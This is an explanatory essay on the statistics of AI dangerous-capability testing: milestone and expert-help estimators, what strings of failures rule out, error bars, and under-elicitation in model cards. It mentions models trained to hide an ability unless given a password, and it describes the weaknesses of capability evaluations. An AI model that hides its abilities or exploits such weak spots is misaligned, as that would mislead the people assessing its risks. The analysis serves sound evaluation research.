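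Sometimes the other route is the same steps in a different order. One task that Phuong and colleagues used involved building a web product, and the milestones had the model sign up for a data service before installing Flask, a package for making websites, though installing Flask first would not be a mistake. A model can sometimes skip a step too. In one of the ten tasks in the later study, a subtask had twelve possible answers, so a model that had failed the work leading up to it could still guess correctly one time in twelve.

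Models also take approaches that the researchers did not plan for. In one problem, they expected the model to work in kilometers per hour, but it used marathons per hour. A model may complete a step without showing it. Some runs missed a milestone only because the model did not submit its result or used the wrong format. Sometimes a model guessed the output of a long program without running it.

The method suits some tasks much better than others. Setting up a Bitcoin wallet, another of Phuong and colleagues' tasks, means downloading the software, creating the wallet and generating an address, and it is hard to think of another way to do it. By contrast, fixing several bugs in a large program has no natural order. Phuong and colleagues found it hard to define milestones for a task about a computer worm, because what happened depended on how another language model responded to it.

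Breaking into a network is more like fixing bugs than setting up a wallet. The error also probably grows as models improve, because a more capable model can get in by more routes.

### Where the later steps begin

Missing routes push the estimate down. The starting points for the later steps can push it either way.

Højmark's team normally began each attempt at a later step from a randomly chosen run in which the model had passed the step before. This worked badly on the agent script task, where GPT-3.5-turbo passed the first step in only 7 of 100 attempts, and all seven solutions were poor. Every attempt at the second step started from one of them, and the combined estimate was 0.1%. When the researchers started from a human-written solution instead, the estimate rose to 4.3%. The choice of starting point, which a model card might not even mention, made the estimate tens of times higher.

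It is not clear which of the two figures was nearer the truth, because the actual rate under strict grading, 1%, came from a single success in 100 runs. A true rate of 0.1% would produce at least one success about 10% of the time, and a true rate of 4.3% would produce no more than one about 7% of the time. The interval around the lower estimate was also too narrow, because it was calculated as if the 100 attempts at the second step were independent, when they shared only seven starting points.

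A clean start can help a model because it removes the model's own mistakes from its context. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models keep a running total over many turns and planted wrong answers in the record of earlier turns. The more mistakes this record contained, the more new ones the models made, and larger models did not solve the problem. But models that reasoned before answering were unaffected. Human-written starting points may therefore inflate the results of today's reasoning models less than they inflated those of GPT-3.5-turbo.

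Liu and Qian (2026), in *Reach or Solve?*, tested starting points more directly, in a text simulation of household chores. They used two versions of a small model, a weaker one trained on demonstrations and a stronger one trained by trial and error. Each version continued from exact copies of the situations it had reached and those the other had reached, all exactly two actions from success. In rooms new to the models, the weaker version finished 44% of the time from its own situations and 59% from the stronger version's. The stronger version finished 94% and 96% of the time.

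The result was less encouraging for capable models in familiar rooms, where the stronger version finished only 58% of the time from the weaker version's situations, against 80% from its own. These comparisons are rough, because the weaker version reached only 16 usable situations in the new rooms and 19 in the familiar ones, and the two versions' situations came from different mixes of tasks. Still, they suggest that one starting point can be harder to finish from than another that is equally close to the goal.

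### Putting a price on an expert's help

If a model never passes some milestone, its estimated success rate for that step is zero, and so is the product of the rates for all the steps. Expert best-of-N is meant to produce a more informative number. At each point where the model has to act, the testers sample N possible actions instead of one and rank them by the probability the model assigns them. An expert picks the first action on the list that seems likely to make progress, and the model continues from there.

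Testers charge the model for this help in bits, a unit of information. If the expert picks the action ranked i, the charge is log₂(i(i + 1)) bits. The testers then convert the charge to a probability by raising 2 to minus the number of bits, which gives 1/(i(i + 1)) for that step:

| Rank of the chosen action | Charge | Implied probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 bit | 1/2 |
| 2 | 2.6 bits | 1/6 |
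| 3 | 3.6 bits | 1/12 |
| 10 | 6.8 bits | 1/110 |

If the expert picks ranks 1, 3, 1 and 2 over four steps, the estimated success rate is 1/2 × 1/12 × 1/2 × 1/6, or 1 in 288.

The formula has some justification. The fractions 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on add up to 1, so they can serve as guesses, made before anyone has seen the task, of how likely the expert is to choose each rank. In information theory, an event with probability p takes −log₂(p) bits to specify, and the formula applies this to the probability of the chosen rank. It also makes sense to count more bits when the expert has to read further down the list.

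The formula measures how surprising the expert's choice is, but testers need to know how often the model would have made progress by itself. If all the sampled actions would work, the model needs no help, yet the expert still picks the action at the top of the list and the estimate falls by half. Ten such steps cut the model's estimated success rate by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, even though the model would never get any of them wrong.

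One of the ten tasks, "double then double", shows this almost perfectly. The model had to submit the number 1, double it, submit the result, and so on through eight milestones. GPT-3.5-turbo succeeded 96% of the time, but the expert best-of-N estimate was 0.4%, which is what the formula gives for eight top-ranked choices in a row (1/256).

Højmark and colleagues sampled 16 actions at each step and made three expert-guided runs per task. The method underestimated the success rate on all ten tasks, and its estimates bore little relation to the actual rates. It put the freon task at 0.2%, although GPT-4o solved it 91% of the time. Its estimate for agent script, the hardest task in the set, was four times higher, at 0.8%, although GPT-3.5-turbo solved that task only 3% of the time. The estimates were too low even though the researchers left failed expert runs out of the averages, which should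 have raised them.

No formula can reliably convert bits to probabilities, because tasks that take the same number of bits can have very different success rates. Suppose an easy task has a success rate of 90% and takes 3 bits, while a hard one has a success rate of 1% and takes 10 bits. Adding seven trivial steps to the end of the easy task, such as printing "hello world", would raise it to 10 bits but leave its success rate at about 90%. Højmark and colleagues thought a different guess about the expert's choices might reduce the problem slightly but would not remove it.

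They traced the error to importance sampling, a standard statistical technique. To study a rare event, a statistician can sample from an altered process that makes the event common, then weight each sample to undo the alteration. The right weight is the sample's probability under the original process divided by its probability under the altered one. Expert guidance is such an alteration, since it makes success much more common. Where almost any action would have worked, the expert has changed very little and the weight should be close to 1, but in expert best-of-N it is never more than 1/2.

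The formula can also overestimate the model's chance of success on a single step. If only one of 16 sampled actions would work but it happens to rank first, the formula treats the model as though it would have made progress half the time. In the ten tasks, the underestimates on easy steps outweighed any such overestimates, but the result could be too high for a very short task with one hard step.

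Asking for expert help works on tasks without clear milestones, and it can bring out behavior that ordinary runs would almost never show. But it is slow, because an expert has to read up to 16 proposals at every step. Two experts may also choose different proposals, and the method gives no interval around its estimate. A developer that reports expert help could describe which steps needed it and what the expert contributed, without turning the help into a probability.

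### The Expert Completion Ratio

The same researchers tried a replacement called the Expert Completion Ratio. The expert still looks at a set of sampled actions, but counts how many would make progress and picks the best one for the model to continue with. If 10 of 10 actions would work at one step, 9 of 10 at the next and 3 of 10 at the last, the estimate is 1 × 0.9 × 0.3, or 27%. Trivial steps now barely lower the estimate, which fixes the main flaw in expert best-of-N.

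In a trial on the same ten tasks, with ten sampled actions at each step, the new estimates were much closer to the actual rates. For "double then double", the estimate was 98% and the actual rate was 96%. For secret santa, a logic puzzle about a gift exchange, the estimate was 36% and the actual rate under outcome grading was 48%. The estimates were still too low on eight of the ten tasks under outcome grading, including the freon task, where the estimate was 24% and the actual rate was 91%.

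This is probably because the method assumes that a run fails after any unhelpful action. If the expert judges that 3 of 10 actions would make progress, the other 7 count as failures, although a model can often notice a mistake and recover. Models have become better at this since 2024, which makes the assumption less realistic.

Another assumption can bias the estimate in the opposite direction. The calculation treats all useful actions as leading to equally good positions, but the expert always continues with the best one. If five actions would make progress but four of them would leave the model in an awkward position, the estimate will be too high. The two errors may partly cancel, but testers can't tell by how much. The researchers tried the method only three times per task, mostly on tasks with high success rates, and did not include it in their paper.

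### How many attempts a clean record covers

All of these methods estimate the chance that one run succeeds. A real attacker can keep trying, so an inability claim should hold for a series of attempts. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (October 2026), Rohith Yanambaka Venkata and three co-authors worked out how far a record of only failures can support such a claim. They found that this depends heavily on how much the attacker loses with each failed attempt.

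Their example comes from Phuong and colleagues, who tested whether two Google models, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra, could do tasks that would help a model spread and sustain itself. One task, "Implement paper", had four milestones. Both models failed all ten attempts at every milestone. Phuong and colleagues multiplied the estimated success rates for the milestones, using a Bayesian formula that allows for the possibility that a model with no successes was unlucky, and reported that a complete run would succeed less than once in 2,700 tries. Ten failed full runs alone would rule out only success rates above about 31%, so nearly all of the reassurance comes from the multiplication.

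Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues instead used the same record to ask how many attempts the model could make before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%. They sought an answer at 97.5% confidence and counted each try at a single milestone as one attempt. The answer is 185 attempts if every failure sends the model back to the beginning, but only 10 if the model keeps the progress it has made.

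A model that passes each step 8.8% of the time would still fail all forty tests one time in forty, so forty failures cannot rule out such a model at 97.5% confidence. If each failure erases all progress, this model needs four successes in a row, which it manages about once in 16,600 tries. If it keeps its progress, it needs only four successes in total. Its chance of getting at least four is about 0.8% in 10 attempts and more than 1% in 11.

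The gap gets much wider for a persistent attacker. With 100 attempts, the same hypothetical model has at most about a 0.6% chance of finishing if failures erase its progress and about a 98% chance if they don't, even though its test record is identical in both cases.

Many real intrusions are closer to the case in which progress survives. If the model steals the dental practice's password and then fails to exploit the website's software, the password still works and the model can try again. A defender who notices the attempt and changes the password sends the model back to an earlier step. The analysis also covers tasks in which failures erase only part of the progress, which fall between the two extremes. A developer that wants to rely on the larger figure would need to show that somebody will detect the failures and undo the progress.

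Testing more also helps far less when progress survives. The following figures show how many attempts different records would cover. They use a simpler formula for the case in which failures erase progress, which gives 169 for the original record instead of 185:

| Record | Attempts covered if failures erase all progress | Attempts covered if progress is kept |
|---|---|---|
| 4 milestones, 10 failures at each | 169 | 10 |
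| 4 milestones, 20 failures at each | 2,427 | 19 |
| 4 milestones, 40 failures at each | 37,061 | 37 |
| 6 milestones, 10 failures at each | 222,455 | 31 |

The last row should make readers careful. If testers divide a task into six milestones instead of four and the model fails ten times at each, the record seems to cover over a thousand times as many attempts when failures erase progress, though the testers have made only twenty more short runs. The extra assurance is real if a model has to pass all six steps separately. If two of the steps are really one, or if a model could skip one, the testers have multiplied by a small number that does not belong in the product. A developer can therefore strengthen its claim by dividing the task into more milestones, and a reader who sees only the final probability would not know.

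Even the 10 attempts depend on what Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call the transport assumption, which the test does not check. The assumption is that the model is never more likely to pass a step in real use than it was when testers placed it at the start of that step. This has to be true in every case, not just on average, whatever has happened in the attempt so far, including anything the model has learned from its failures or been told by a user.

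To see why, suppose that in one run out of ten a model starts with a good general approach, such as writing its own scanning tool, and then passes every step. In the other nine runs it passes none. If testers start it afresh at each of two milestones, it will pass each one 10% of the time, and they will multiply the two rates to estimate a full-task rate of 1%. The true rate is 10%, because a run that starts with the good approach passes both milestones. With five milestones, the estimate would be 1 in 100,000 and the true rate would still be 10%.

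This error is largest when testers use starting points written by humans. If they continue from the model's own successful runs, as Højmark's team did, the good approach carries over into the next step. But if the model has never passed a step, there are no successful runs to continue from, so testers have to use prepared starting points.

Like the milestone method, the calculation also assumes no alternative routes or skipped steps. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues state these conditions and do not present their figures as a finding about Gemini. The contrast between 185 and 10 is the more useful result because it appears even when all the conditions hold.

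### Methods from the study of rare events

Engineers have long had to estimate how often a bridge or a reactor will fail without waiting for it to happen. Højmark and colleagues recommended that language model evaluators borrow from this work. The milestone method already resembles an established technique, subset simulation, which also breaks a rare event into a chain of more likely ones.

A related technique, adaptive multilevel splitting, doesn't require choosing milestones in advance. A computer scores many samples by how close they come to the event, discards the lowest scorers, makes varied copies of the rest, and repeats. It then multiplies the fractions that survived each round to estimate the event's probability. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) adapts this method to the internal activity of small language models to estimate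 how often a model would produce a particular word or fragment. The true probabilities were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion.

They also found that the best estimator depends on which mistakes are worse. Their own estimator often did best when they penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally. When they penalized underestimates much more heavily, an older method that tended to overestimate could do better. They suggest that auditors of catastrophic risks might reasonably prefer the method that overestimates. Both of Google DeepMind's estimators err toward underestimating, which is the wrong direction by that standard.

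*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) returns to importance sampling and calculates the weights properly. The method samples from a copy of the model altered to produce the rare event much more often, then corrects for the alteration. For one family of events rarer than one in ten million, this was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling. With 128 samples from GPT-2, however, 5% of the estimates for the rarest events were still off by more than a factor of about 16.

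Neither team tried its method on a long task that uses tools, such as the attack on the dental practice. The models were tiny by current standards, and the events were simple enough for the researchers to work out the true probabilities independently. Yang and colleagues' method needs a smooth measure of how close an output is to the event, which is easy to define for the appearance of a word but much harder for the theft of a database. It also requires access to the model's weights, so outside evaluators would need the developer's cooperation to use it on most frontier models. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as still in its infancy.

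## Few tasks, few runs and missing error bars

A count of complete successes is the most direct evidence for an inability claim, because interpreting it doesn't require readers to multiply milestone rates or estimate the value of an expert's help. But the counts in model cards often come from few runs on few tasks. No model finished the retailer network in OpenAI's cyber range without solver code, but OpenAI made only 30 runs per configuration and tested only one such network. More runs would give a better estimate of o3's success rate on that network, but they wouldn't show how it would do on other retailers' networks.

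### More runs or more tasks

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US government's standards agency, NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on the tasks in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is how well it would do across the wider set of similar tasks. By running the same tasks enough times, testers can measure benchmark accuracy as precisely as they like, but their estimate of generalized accuracy will still be uncertain because it depends on which tasks they chose.

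Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, work out how the two uncertainties combine. If testers make N runs on each of M tasks, the variance of the average success rate is:

(B + W/N) / M

B is the variance of the model's true success rate across tasks. W is the variance of a single run's outcome on a given task, averaged over tasks. Adding runs per task reduces W/N but not B, while adding tasks reduces the whole expression.

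The figures below assume that the true success rates are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, so B = 1/12 and W = 1/6. The standard error is the typical size of the error due to chance.

| Design | Total runs | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 tasks, 10 runs each | 40 | 15.8 |
| 4 tasks, 1,000 runs each | 4,000 | 14.4 |
| 20 tasks, 2 runs each | 40 | 9.1 |
| 40 tasks, 1 run each | 40 | 7.9 |

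When an estimate comes from 40 runs on four tasks, making a hundred times as many runs on those tasks hardly improves it, while spreading the 40 runs over 40 tasks halves the error.

An evaluator who counts repeated runs of the same task as separate tasks will report error bars that are much too narrow. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 runs each and got an average success rate of 48%, with a standard error of 7.3 percentage points. When they treated the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks, the average was the same but the standard error fell to 2.5 points.

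They also compared a version of the Qwen model before and after extra training, on tasks that imitate office work. On 104 banking support tasks, the training raised the average success rate from 47.9% to 62.4%, but the measured rate fell on 28 of the tasks. Some of those falls were small enough to be chance. Still, someone picking three of the 104 tasks at random would have about an 18% chance of getting at least two on which the trained model scored worse.

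### What thirty failures rule out

If a model succeeds with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent, it fails n times in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the one-sided 95% upper bound on the success rate:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the true rate were above this bound, n straight failures would occur less than 5% of the time. The bound is about 9.5% for 30 runs and about 17% for 16 runs.

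OpenAI's main metric for the unaided runs was pass@12, so the more relevant figure is the chance of at least one success in 12 runs. That chance is about 70% if the success rate per run is 9.5%, and about 89% if it is 17%.

| Runs, all failures | Upper bound for one run | Upper bound for 12 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 97.3% |
| 16 | 17.1% | 89.4% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 69.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 30.2% |
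| 299 | 1.0% | 11.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3.5% |

A chart of pass@12 would show o3 at 0% on the retailer network, but the runs alone can't rule out a true value of nearly 70%. OpenAI would have needed about 700 runs, all of them failures, to bring that upper bound below 5%.

The bound is only an upper limit on the success rate, and partial progress helps a reader judge how far below it the true rate probably lies. A model that could never break into the retailer network would also fail 30 times, and the models made little progress there without help, which suggests a true rate at or near zero. A rate near the bound is more plausible for o4-mini on the simpler scenario, where it reached every scored milestone unaided.

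OpenAI also tested more than one version of each model, for example with and without web browsing. If it made 30 runs with each of three equally capable versions of o3, the 90 failures would lower the bound to 3.3% for one run and 33% for 12 runs.

Thirty failures are much weaker evidence against low success rates than against high ones. A model that succeeds 1% of the time has about a 74% chance of failing all 30 runs, but about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts.

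Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same arithmetic to tests in which evaluators try to get harmful answers out of a model, building on a bound that Hanley and Lippman-Hand published in 1983. At a harm rate of 1%, testers need 299 clean trials to keep the chance of wrongly passing the model below 5%. Rarer harms are much harder to rule out. A model that gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 prompts is 77% as likely to produce a clean record on 520 prompts as one that does so once in 2,000, so a clean record is only weak evidence that the model tested is the better one.

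### When runs fail together

All these bounds assume that the runs are independent and share one success rate. But if the testers' software cuts off long file listings, as in the dental practice example, all 30 runs may get stuck at the same step for the same reason, and together they would provide little more evidence than one run. The bound would still be correct for the model with that software, but an attacker whose software worked properly could have a much higher success rate.

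An attacker's own attempts can depend on one another too. Twelve attempts with the same bad prompt may all fail, and then the extra attempts add little. An attacker who reads the record of each failure and changes the prompt may do much better than the calculation suggests.

The testers also need to decide how many runs to make and what will count as a clean record before they see any results. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* warns that a rule chosen afterwards needs its own calculation. Suppose a model succeeds in 9.5% of runs. Whenever a series of 30 runs contains a success, the testers find something wrong with the setup, fix it and start again. If the fixes don't change the success rate, each series has a 5% chance of containing only failures, so the chance of at least one clean series in five is about 23%. Testers should fix a faulty test, but readers need to know about the series they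 discarded.

### Error bars that vanish

Many evaluators calculate their error bars with the bootstrap. They randomly draw a new set of the same size from the runs they observed, allowing repeats, and calculate its success rate. They do this thousands of times and report the range that covers the middle 95% of these rates.

If all 30 observed runs failed, every new set also consists of 30 failures, and the interval goes from 0% to 0%. The textbook formula for the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), fails in the same way, because it uses the observed success rate for p and is zero when p is zero. Milletarì and Kundu point out that the usual estimate of pass@k has the same problem, since with no successes the estimate and its estimated standard error are both zero for every k.

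If all 30 runs fail, the bootstrap interval is 0% to 0%, but if one succeeds, it is 0% to 10%. An evaluator would therefore report complete certainty in the first case and considerable doubt in the second, although the evidence is nearly the same.

OpenAI warned in the o3 card that its 95% intervals on pass@1 could be too tight for very small datasets, especially when a problem's pass rate is near 0% or 100% and there are few attempts. It computed the intervals with a bootstrap that resampled the attempts at each problem. It said this method captures variation between repeated attempts at the same problem but not all of the variation between problems.

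This is a fair and clear warning, and both parts of it apply to the cyber range, where OpenAI had two scenarios and no unaided successes. But the warning is in the introduction to the capability tests, and the cybersecurity summary says "unable" without repeating it. A reader who skipped to the summary would have no reason to think that "unable" might mean "succeeds less than about one time in ten".

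The textbook formula for error bars relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), and better methods are easy to use. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, using models whose true success rates they knew, and checked how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. The textbook and bootstrap intervals missed it too often. Even with 100 questions, the textbook method's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

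Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval, which uses a different formula for success rates, or a Bayesian interval, which starts from an assumption about which rates are plausible and updates it with the results. They consider the exact, or Clopper–Pearson, interval wider than necessary. Some extra width is a minor problem for a claim that a model can't do something, because the more serious mistake is to set the upper limit too low.

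### One network challenge out of three

Anthropic based part of its assessment of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 on even fewer tasks. In the 2025 model card, it described network challenges as a key indicator of catastrophic cyber risk. In these challenges, a model has to explore a network and attack several connected machines. Anthropic used four, one easy and three medium, and gave each model 30 attempts at each (pass@30). Opus 4 solved the easy one and one medium one, while Sonnet 4 solved only the easy one. Anthropic concluded that neither model showed catastrophically risky cyber abilities.

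Five methods give the following 95% intervals for Opus 4's result on the medium challenges and for the 30 failures on the retailer network. The intervals are two-sided, so the upper limits for 0 out of 30 are a little higher than the one-sided 9.5%.

| Method | 0 out of 30 runs | 1 out of 3 challenges |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook formula | 0% to 0% | −20% to 87% |
| Bootstrap | 0% to 0% | 0% to 100% |
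| Wilson | 0% to 11.4% | 6% to 79% |
| Bayesian, all rates equally plausible at first | 0.1% to 11.2% | 7% to 81% |
| Exact | 0% to 11.6% | 1% to 91% |

The three reasonable methods give nearly the same result for the 30 runs, so the choice between them matters much less than avoiding the other two. Three challenges are too few for any method to give a precise estimate. The exact interval is 1% to 91%, so Opus 4 might solve almost none of the medium network challenges that Anthropic could have built, or almost all of them. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 are one challenge apart, which is too small a gap to show that they differ on this kind of task.

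Even that interval is valid only if the three challenges are equivalent to a random sample of medium-difficulty networks. There is no list of such networks to sample from, and Anthropic developed its challenges with expert partners, aiming to make them harder than public ones and closer to real attacks. That is a sensible way to design a test, but it isn't random sampling. If all three networks happened to require the same trick, a model that didn't know it would fail all three, and those failures would be evidence about only one task.

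Milletarì and Kundu note that deliberately selected or related tasks may need a different statistical model, and that more attempts can't make up for an unrepresentative mix of tasks. Kaur likewise treats representativeness and sample size as separate requirements, so a test of any size can be unrepresentative.

An unrepresentative task can still support a safety claim if it is unusually easy, because a model's failure on an easy network, such as AISI's undefended ranges, is more reassuring than failure on a typical one. A developer that can run only three tasks and wants to show that its model lacks a capability should therefore choose tasks somewhat easier than their real-world equivalents.

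The count of solved challenges, like OpenAI's pass/fail tables, also doesn't show how often the model succeeded. The model failed all 30 attempts at each unsolved challenge, but as on the retailer network, that result is compatible with a success rate of up to 9.5%.

### Advice for small tests

Researchers at developers, universities and government agencies have given evaluators a fair amount of advice on these problems. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) criticized the lack of error bars in most question-and-answer tests and recommended calculating them with the textbook formula. Bowyer and colleagues agreed that tests need error bars but objected to using that formula on tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. Most tests of dangerous cyber abilities are far smaller than that.

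The most extensive evidence on the number of runs comes from ordinary programming tasks. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs on a coding benchmark. They found that runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of the text the model produced, and that these small differences grew into different strategies. They recommend several independent runs per task and a power analysis, which calculates before testing how many runs are needed to detect a difference of a given size. They also suggest reporting pass@k together with the chance that all k runs succeed, to show the optimistic and pessimistic views. *Don’t Pass@𝑘*, however, argues that pass@k is unstable when there are few runs, and proposes replacing it with a Bayesian estimate and interval for the underlying success rate.

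For an inability claim, the equivalent of a power analysis is to decide what success rate would be worrying and do enough runs to rule it out. A developer that would worry about a 1% success rate needs 299 runs without a success.

In 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, published official guidance titled *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. The guidance advises evaluators to run each item several times, use power analysis where possible to choose the number of items, and report results with standard errors or intervals. It doesn't cover tests, such as cyber ranges, in which a model uses tools to carry out long tasks. It says many of its practices also apply to those tests, but refers readers elsewhere for the details.

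NIST advises evaluators to state whether they are estimating benchmark or generalized accuracy, and on what assumptions. It also demonstrates a statistical model that estimates each question's difficulty along with each AI model's ability, using data from 22 AI models and three established benchmarks. The statistical model often gives narrower intervals but requires more assumptions. It would help little with three network challenges, because three results are too few to show how much difficulty varies.

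### What recent cards disclose

Developers follow some of this advice. In the o3 card, OpenAI gave the number of scenarios, the number of runs and its method for calculating intervals on pass@1. In the Opus 4 card, Anthropic gave the number of challenges and attempts for its cyber results, but no intervals. For three larger test networks of 25 to 50 machines each, it said only that Opus 4 generally did better than an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, so readers can't calculate anything from those results.

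More recent cards are just as uneven. On Cybench, Zhang and colleagues' capture-the-flag benchmark, Anthropic ran Claude Mythos Preview ten times on each of 35 challenges, down from 30 times for earlier models. It reported a 100% success rate, where a bootstrap interval would have zero width, as it does at 0%. OpenAI gave a run count for its pass/fail range results in December 2025, but none for VulnLMP in the GPT-5.5 card.

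Missing counts are a more serious fault than missing intervals, because readers can calculate an interval from the counts. For example, the GPT-5.5 card reports without an error bar that the model completed one of AISI's ranges in 1 of 10 attempts, but a reader can work out that the exact 95% interval is 0.3% to 44.5%. A result reported only as "generally higher performance" doesn't give readers enough information to do this.

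### The case for a few expensive tasks

Developers have a good reason for using so few tasks. Experts need time to design, build and check a realistic network, and a single run on it may last hours. Bowyer and colleagues observe that specialized tests are small largely because good ones are expensive. Their examples include a set of 510 annotated legal contracts that cost an estimated $2 million. Bjarnason and colleagues concede that their recommendations would make testing more expensive.

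High building costs can justify many runs on a few tasks. If a new network costs as much as 200 runs, and success rates vary as in the first table, the formula given there implies that a fixed budget is best spent on about 20 runs per network (√(200 × W/B)). OpenAI's 16 to 30 runs per scenario are close to that. By this estimate, the number of runs was reasonable, and the main statistical weakness of the o3 test was that it had only two scenarios.

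A few well-chosen tasks can also be more informative than many poor ones. Kaur shows that the value of a clean record depends on how differently a dangerous model and a safe one would perform on the test. Suppose a dangerous model would succeed at a task 90% of the time and a safe one 10%. A single failure then cuts the odds that the model is dangerous by a factor of nine. If the test instead used prompts that elicit harmful responses from the dangerous model once in 1,000 tries and from the safe one once in 2,000, the same reduction would take about 4,400 clean results. A hundred trivial puzzles that every model solves would provide no evidence about whether a model is dangerous, even if the error bars were narrow.

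This is a strong defense of small tests, but it works only if the developer has some idea how often a dangerous model would succeed. Suppose a model capable of serious attacks would finish the retailer network in 10% of runs and a harmless one never would. Then 30 failed runs cut the odds that the tested model is dangerous by a factor of about 24. If the dangerous model would finish in only 1% of runs, the factor is 1.4. OpenAI gave no estimate of this rate in the o3 card, and it would have been hard to make one before any model had finished the network unaided.

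Anthropic defended its network challenges by arguing that they are realistic enough to make any success significant. That is a good reason to take a success seriously, but a claim that a model can't do something depends on its failures. By Anthropic's reasoning, the one medium challenge Opus 4 solved was a significant warning, and the two it failed were only weak evidence that it couldn't attack a real network.

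## Whether the model was tested at full strength

More runs can't correct a handicap that every run shares, such as the faulty software in the dental practice example. Evaluators call it under-elicitation when a handicap like this lowers a model's scores, including those for partial progress.

### Failures that testers could fix

A model can fall short on the dental network for reasons that have little to do with its skill as an intruder:

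- It lacks a tool, such as a browser for examining the practice's website.
- It stops early, for example by reporting what it has found and suggesting that a person finish the job.
- It finds the password but writes its next command in a format that the testers' software rejects.
- It refuses to break into a dental practice.
- It reaches its computing limit while still working on step 4.
- It would succeed in one run out of ten, but the testers make only one.

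In guidelines from March 2024, METR advised evaluators to sort failures by how easily someone could fix them. A failure is "spurious" if a bug fix, a better prompt or a little training would remove it on nearly any task, as is usually the case with refusals and formatting errors. A "real" failure has no obvious fix, as when the model misunderstands a difficult technical idea. A "tradeoff" failure has a fix that would cause trouble on other tasks. For example, a model that checks every step may run out of budget on one task, but telling it to check less may cause more mistakes on others.

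METR wanted evaluators to fix every spurious failure, even in the final test. They could repair the problem and rerun the task, patch the mistake and let the run continue, or count the run as a success. Evaluators were to work on real failures using a separate set of practice tasks and leave alone any that remained in the final test, so that they didn't tune the model to the test. They were also to read every imperfect run, record why it failed, and declare that they knew of no easy way to improve the score dramatically. An outsider with the records could check most of this.

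When testers patch a model's mistake and let the run continue, it looks a lot like giving a hint. This seems fair when they fix something any user could fix with a short script, such as a misplaced quotation mark, but it would not be fair if they also corrected the model's choice of target.

METR called its recommendations informed guesses and had not yet carried out a full evaluation that followed them. It also suggested testing the elicitation method itself on a "password-locked" model, which researchers have trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. If the method can't recover an ability that testers know is there, they have little reason to trust it on a new model.

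Meta's testing with its own benchmark, CyberSecEval 2, is an extreme example of poor elicitation. Language models scored badly, and Meta concluded that they were unlikely to disrupt cyberattack and defense. When other researchers let the models use tools and reason step by step, the score on one test rose from 5% to 100%, according to Stein-Perlman's *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals* (2025). Meta listed the lack of tools and reasoning as a limitation in the next version of the benchmark but kept the same method.

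### Small losses over a long task

Most elicitation problems are less severe than Meta's, but a modest loss at each step compounds. Suppose a model completes each step of a task 95% of the time with good tools and 90% of the time with clumsy ones, and one failed step ends the run.

| Steps in the task | Full-task success rate, good tools | Full-task success rate, clumsy tools |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 59% |
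| 20 | 36% | 12% |
| 50 | 7.7% | 0.5% |

If testers run the 50-step task 30 times, they have about a 91% chance of seeing at least one success with the good tools and about a 14% chance with the clumsy ones. A success rate five percentage points lower on each step would therefore usually cause all 30 runs to fail.

Clumsy tools lower milestone scores less. On the 50-step task, the model would complete about 17.5 steps on average with the good tools and about 9 with the clumsy ones.

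The calculation overstates the damage for a model that can detect a failed step and retry, as current models often do, and understates it when a bug stops every run at the same place.

### The RE-Bench discrepancy

The best-known dispute about elicitation concerns RE-Bench, METR's set of research engineering tasks. The tasks stand in for AI research. Developers worry that a model able to automate such work could speed up AI development beyond their control. On each task, the starting solution given to the model scores 0 and an expert's solution scores 1, though scores can go above 1.

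Stein-Perlman compared Anthropic's results on part of this benchmark with METR's. Anthropic had measured 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6 (the informal name for the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and 0.24 for its successor, Sonnet 3.7. METR had earlier obtained 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6 on the same tasks, so the gap between the two testers' scores for that model was ten times the gap between Anthropic's scores for the two models.

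Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* (2025) confirms the newer model's score of 0.2386. Anthropic described the improvement over the older model as very mild and within the noise, which is consistent with Stein-Perlman's figure of 0.21. Anthropic had run a modified version of four of the tasks, and had already noted that its scores were "not directly comparable to METR's" because of differences in internal infrastructure, which it hoped to reduce.

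That caveat is legitimate, but it explains very little. Stein-Perlman thought Anthropic should have mentioned METR's result and estimated how much of the gap came from weaker elicitation. He also pointed out that Anthropic had run only four trials on one task, although the results varied a lot between trials.

He acknowledged that METR's way of reporting its results seemed complicated and that he had not investigated it. If METR reported the best of several attempts and Anthropic reported the average, equally capable setups could have produced very different numbers. The discrepancy therefore doesn't prove that Anthropic's prompts or tools were worse than METR's, but it does show that a reader who saw only Anthropic's number would have had a poor idea of what the older model could do.

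The discrepancy alone would not have overturned Anthropic's conclusion. If Sonnet 3.7's score had been too low by the same factor, about 2.4, the corrected score would have been 0.58, still well short of the expert's solution. Anthropic also relied on other tests. But if one score was this sensitive to the setup, the others may have been too.

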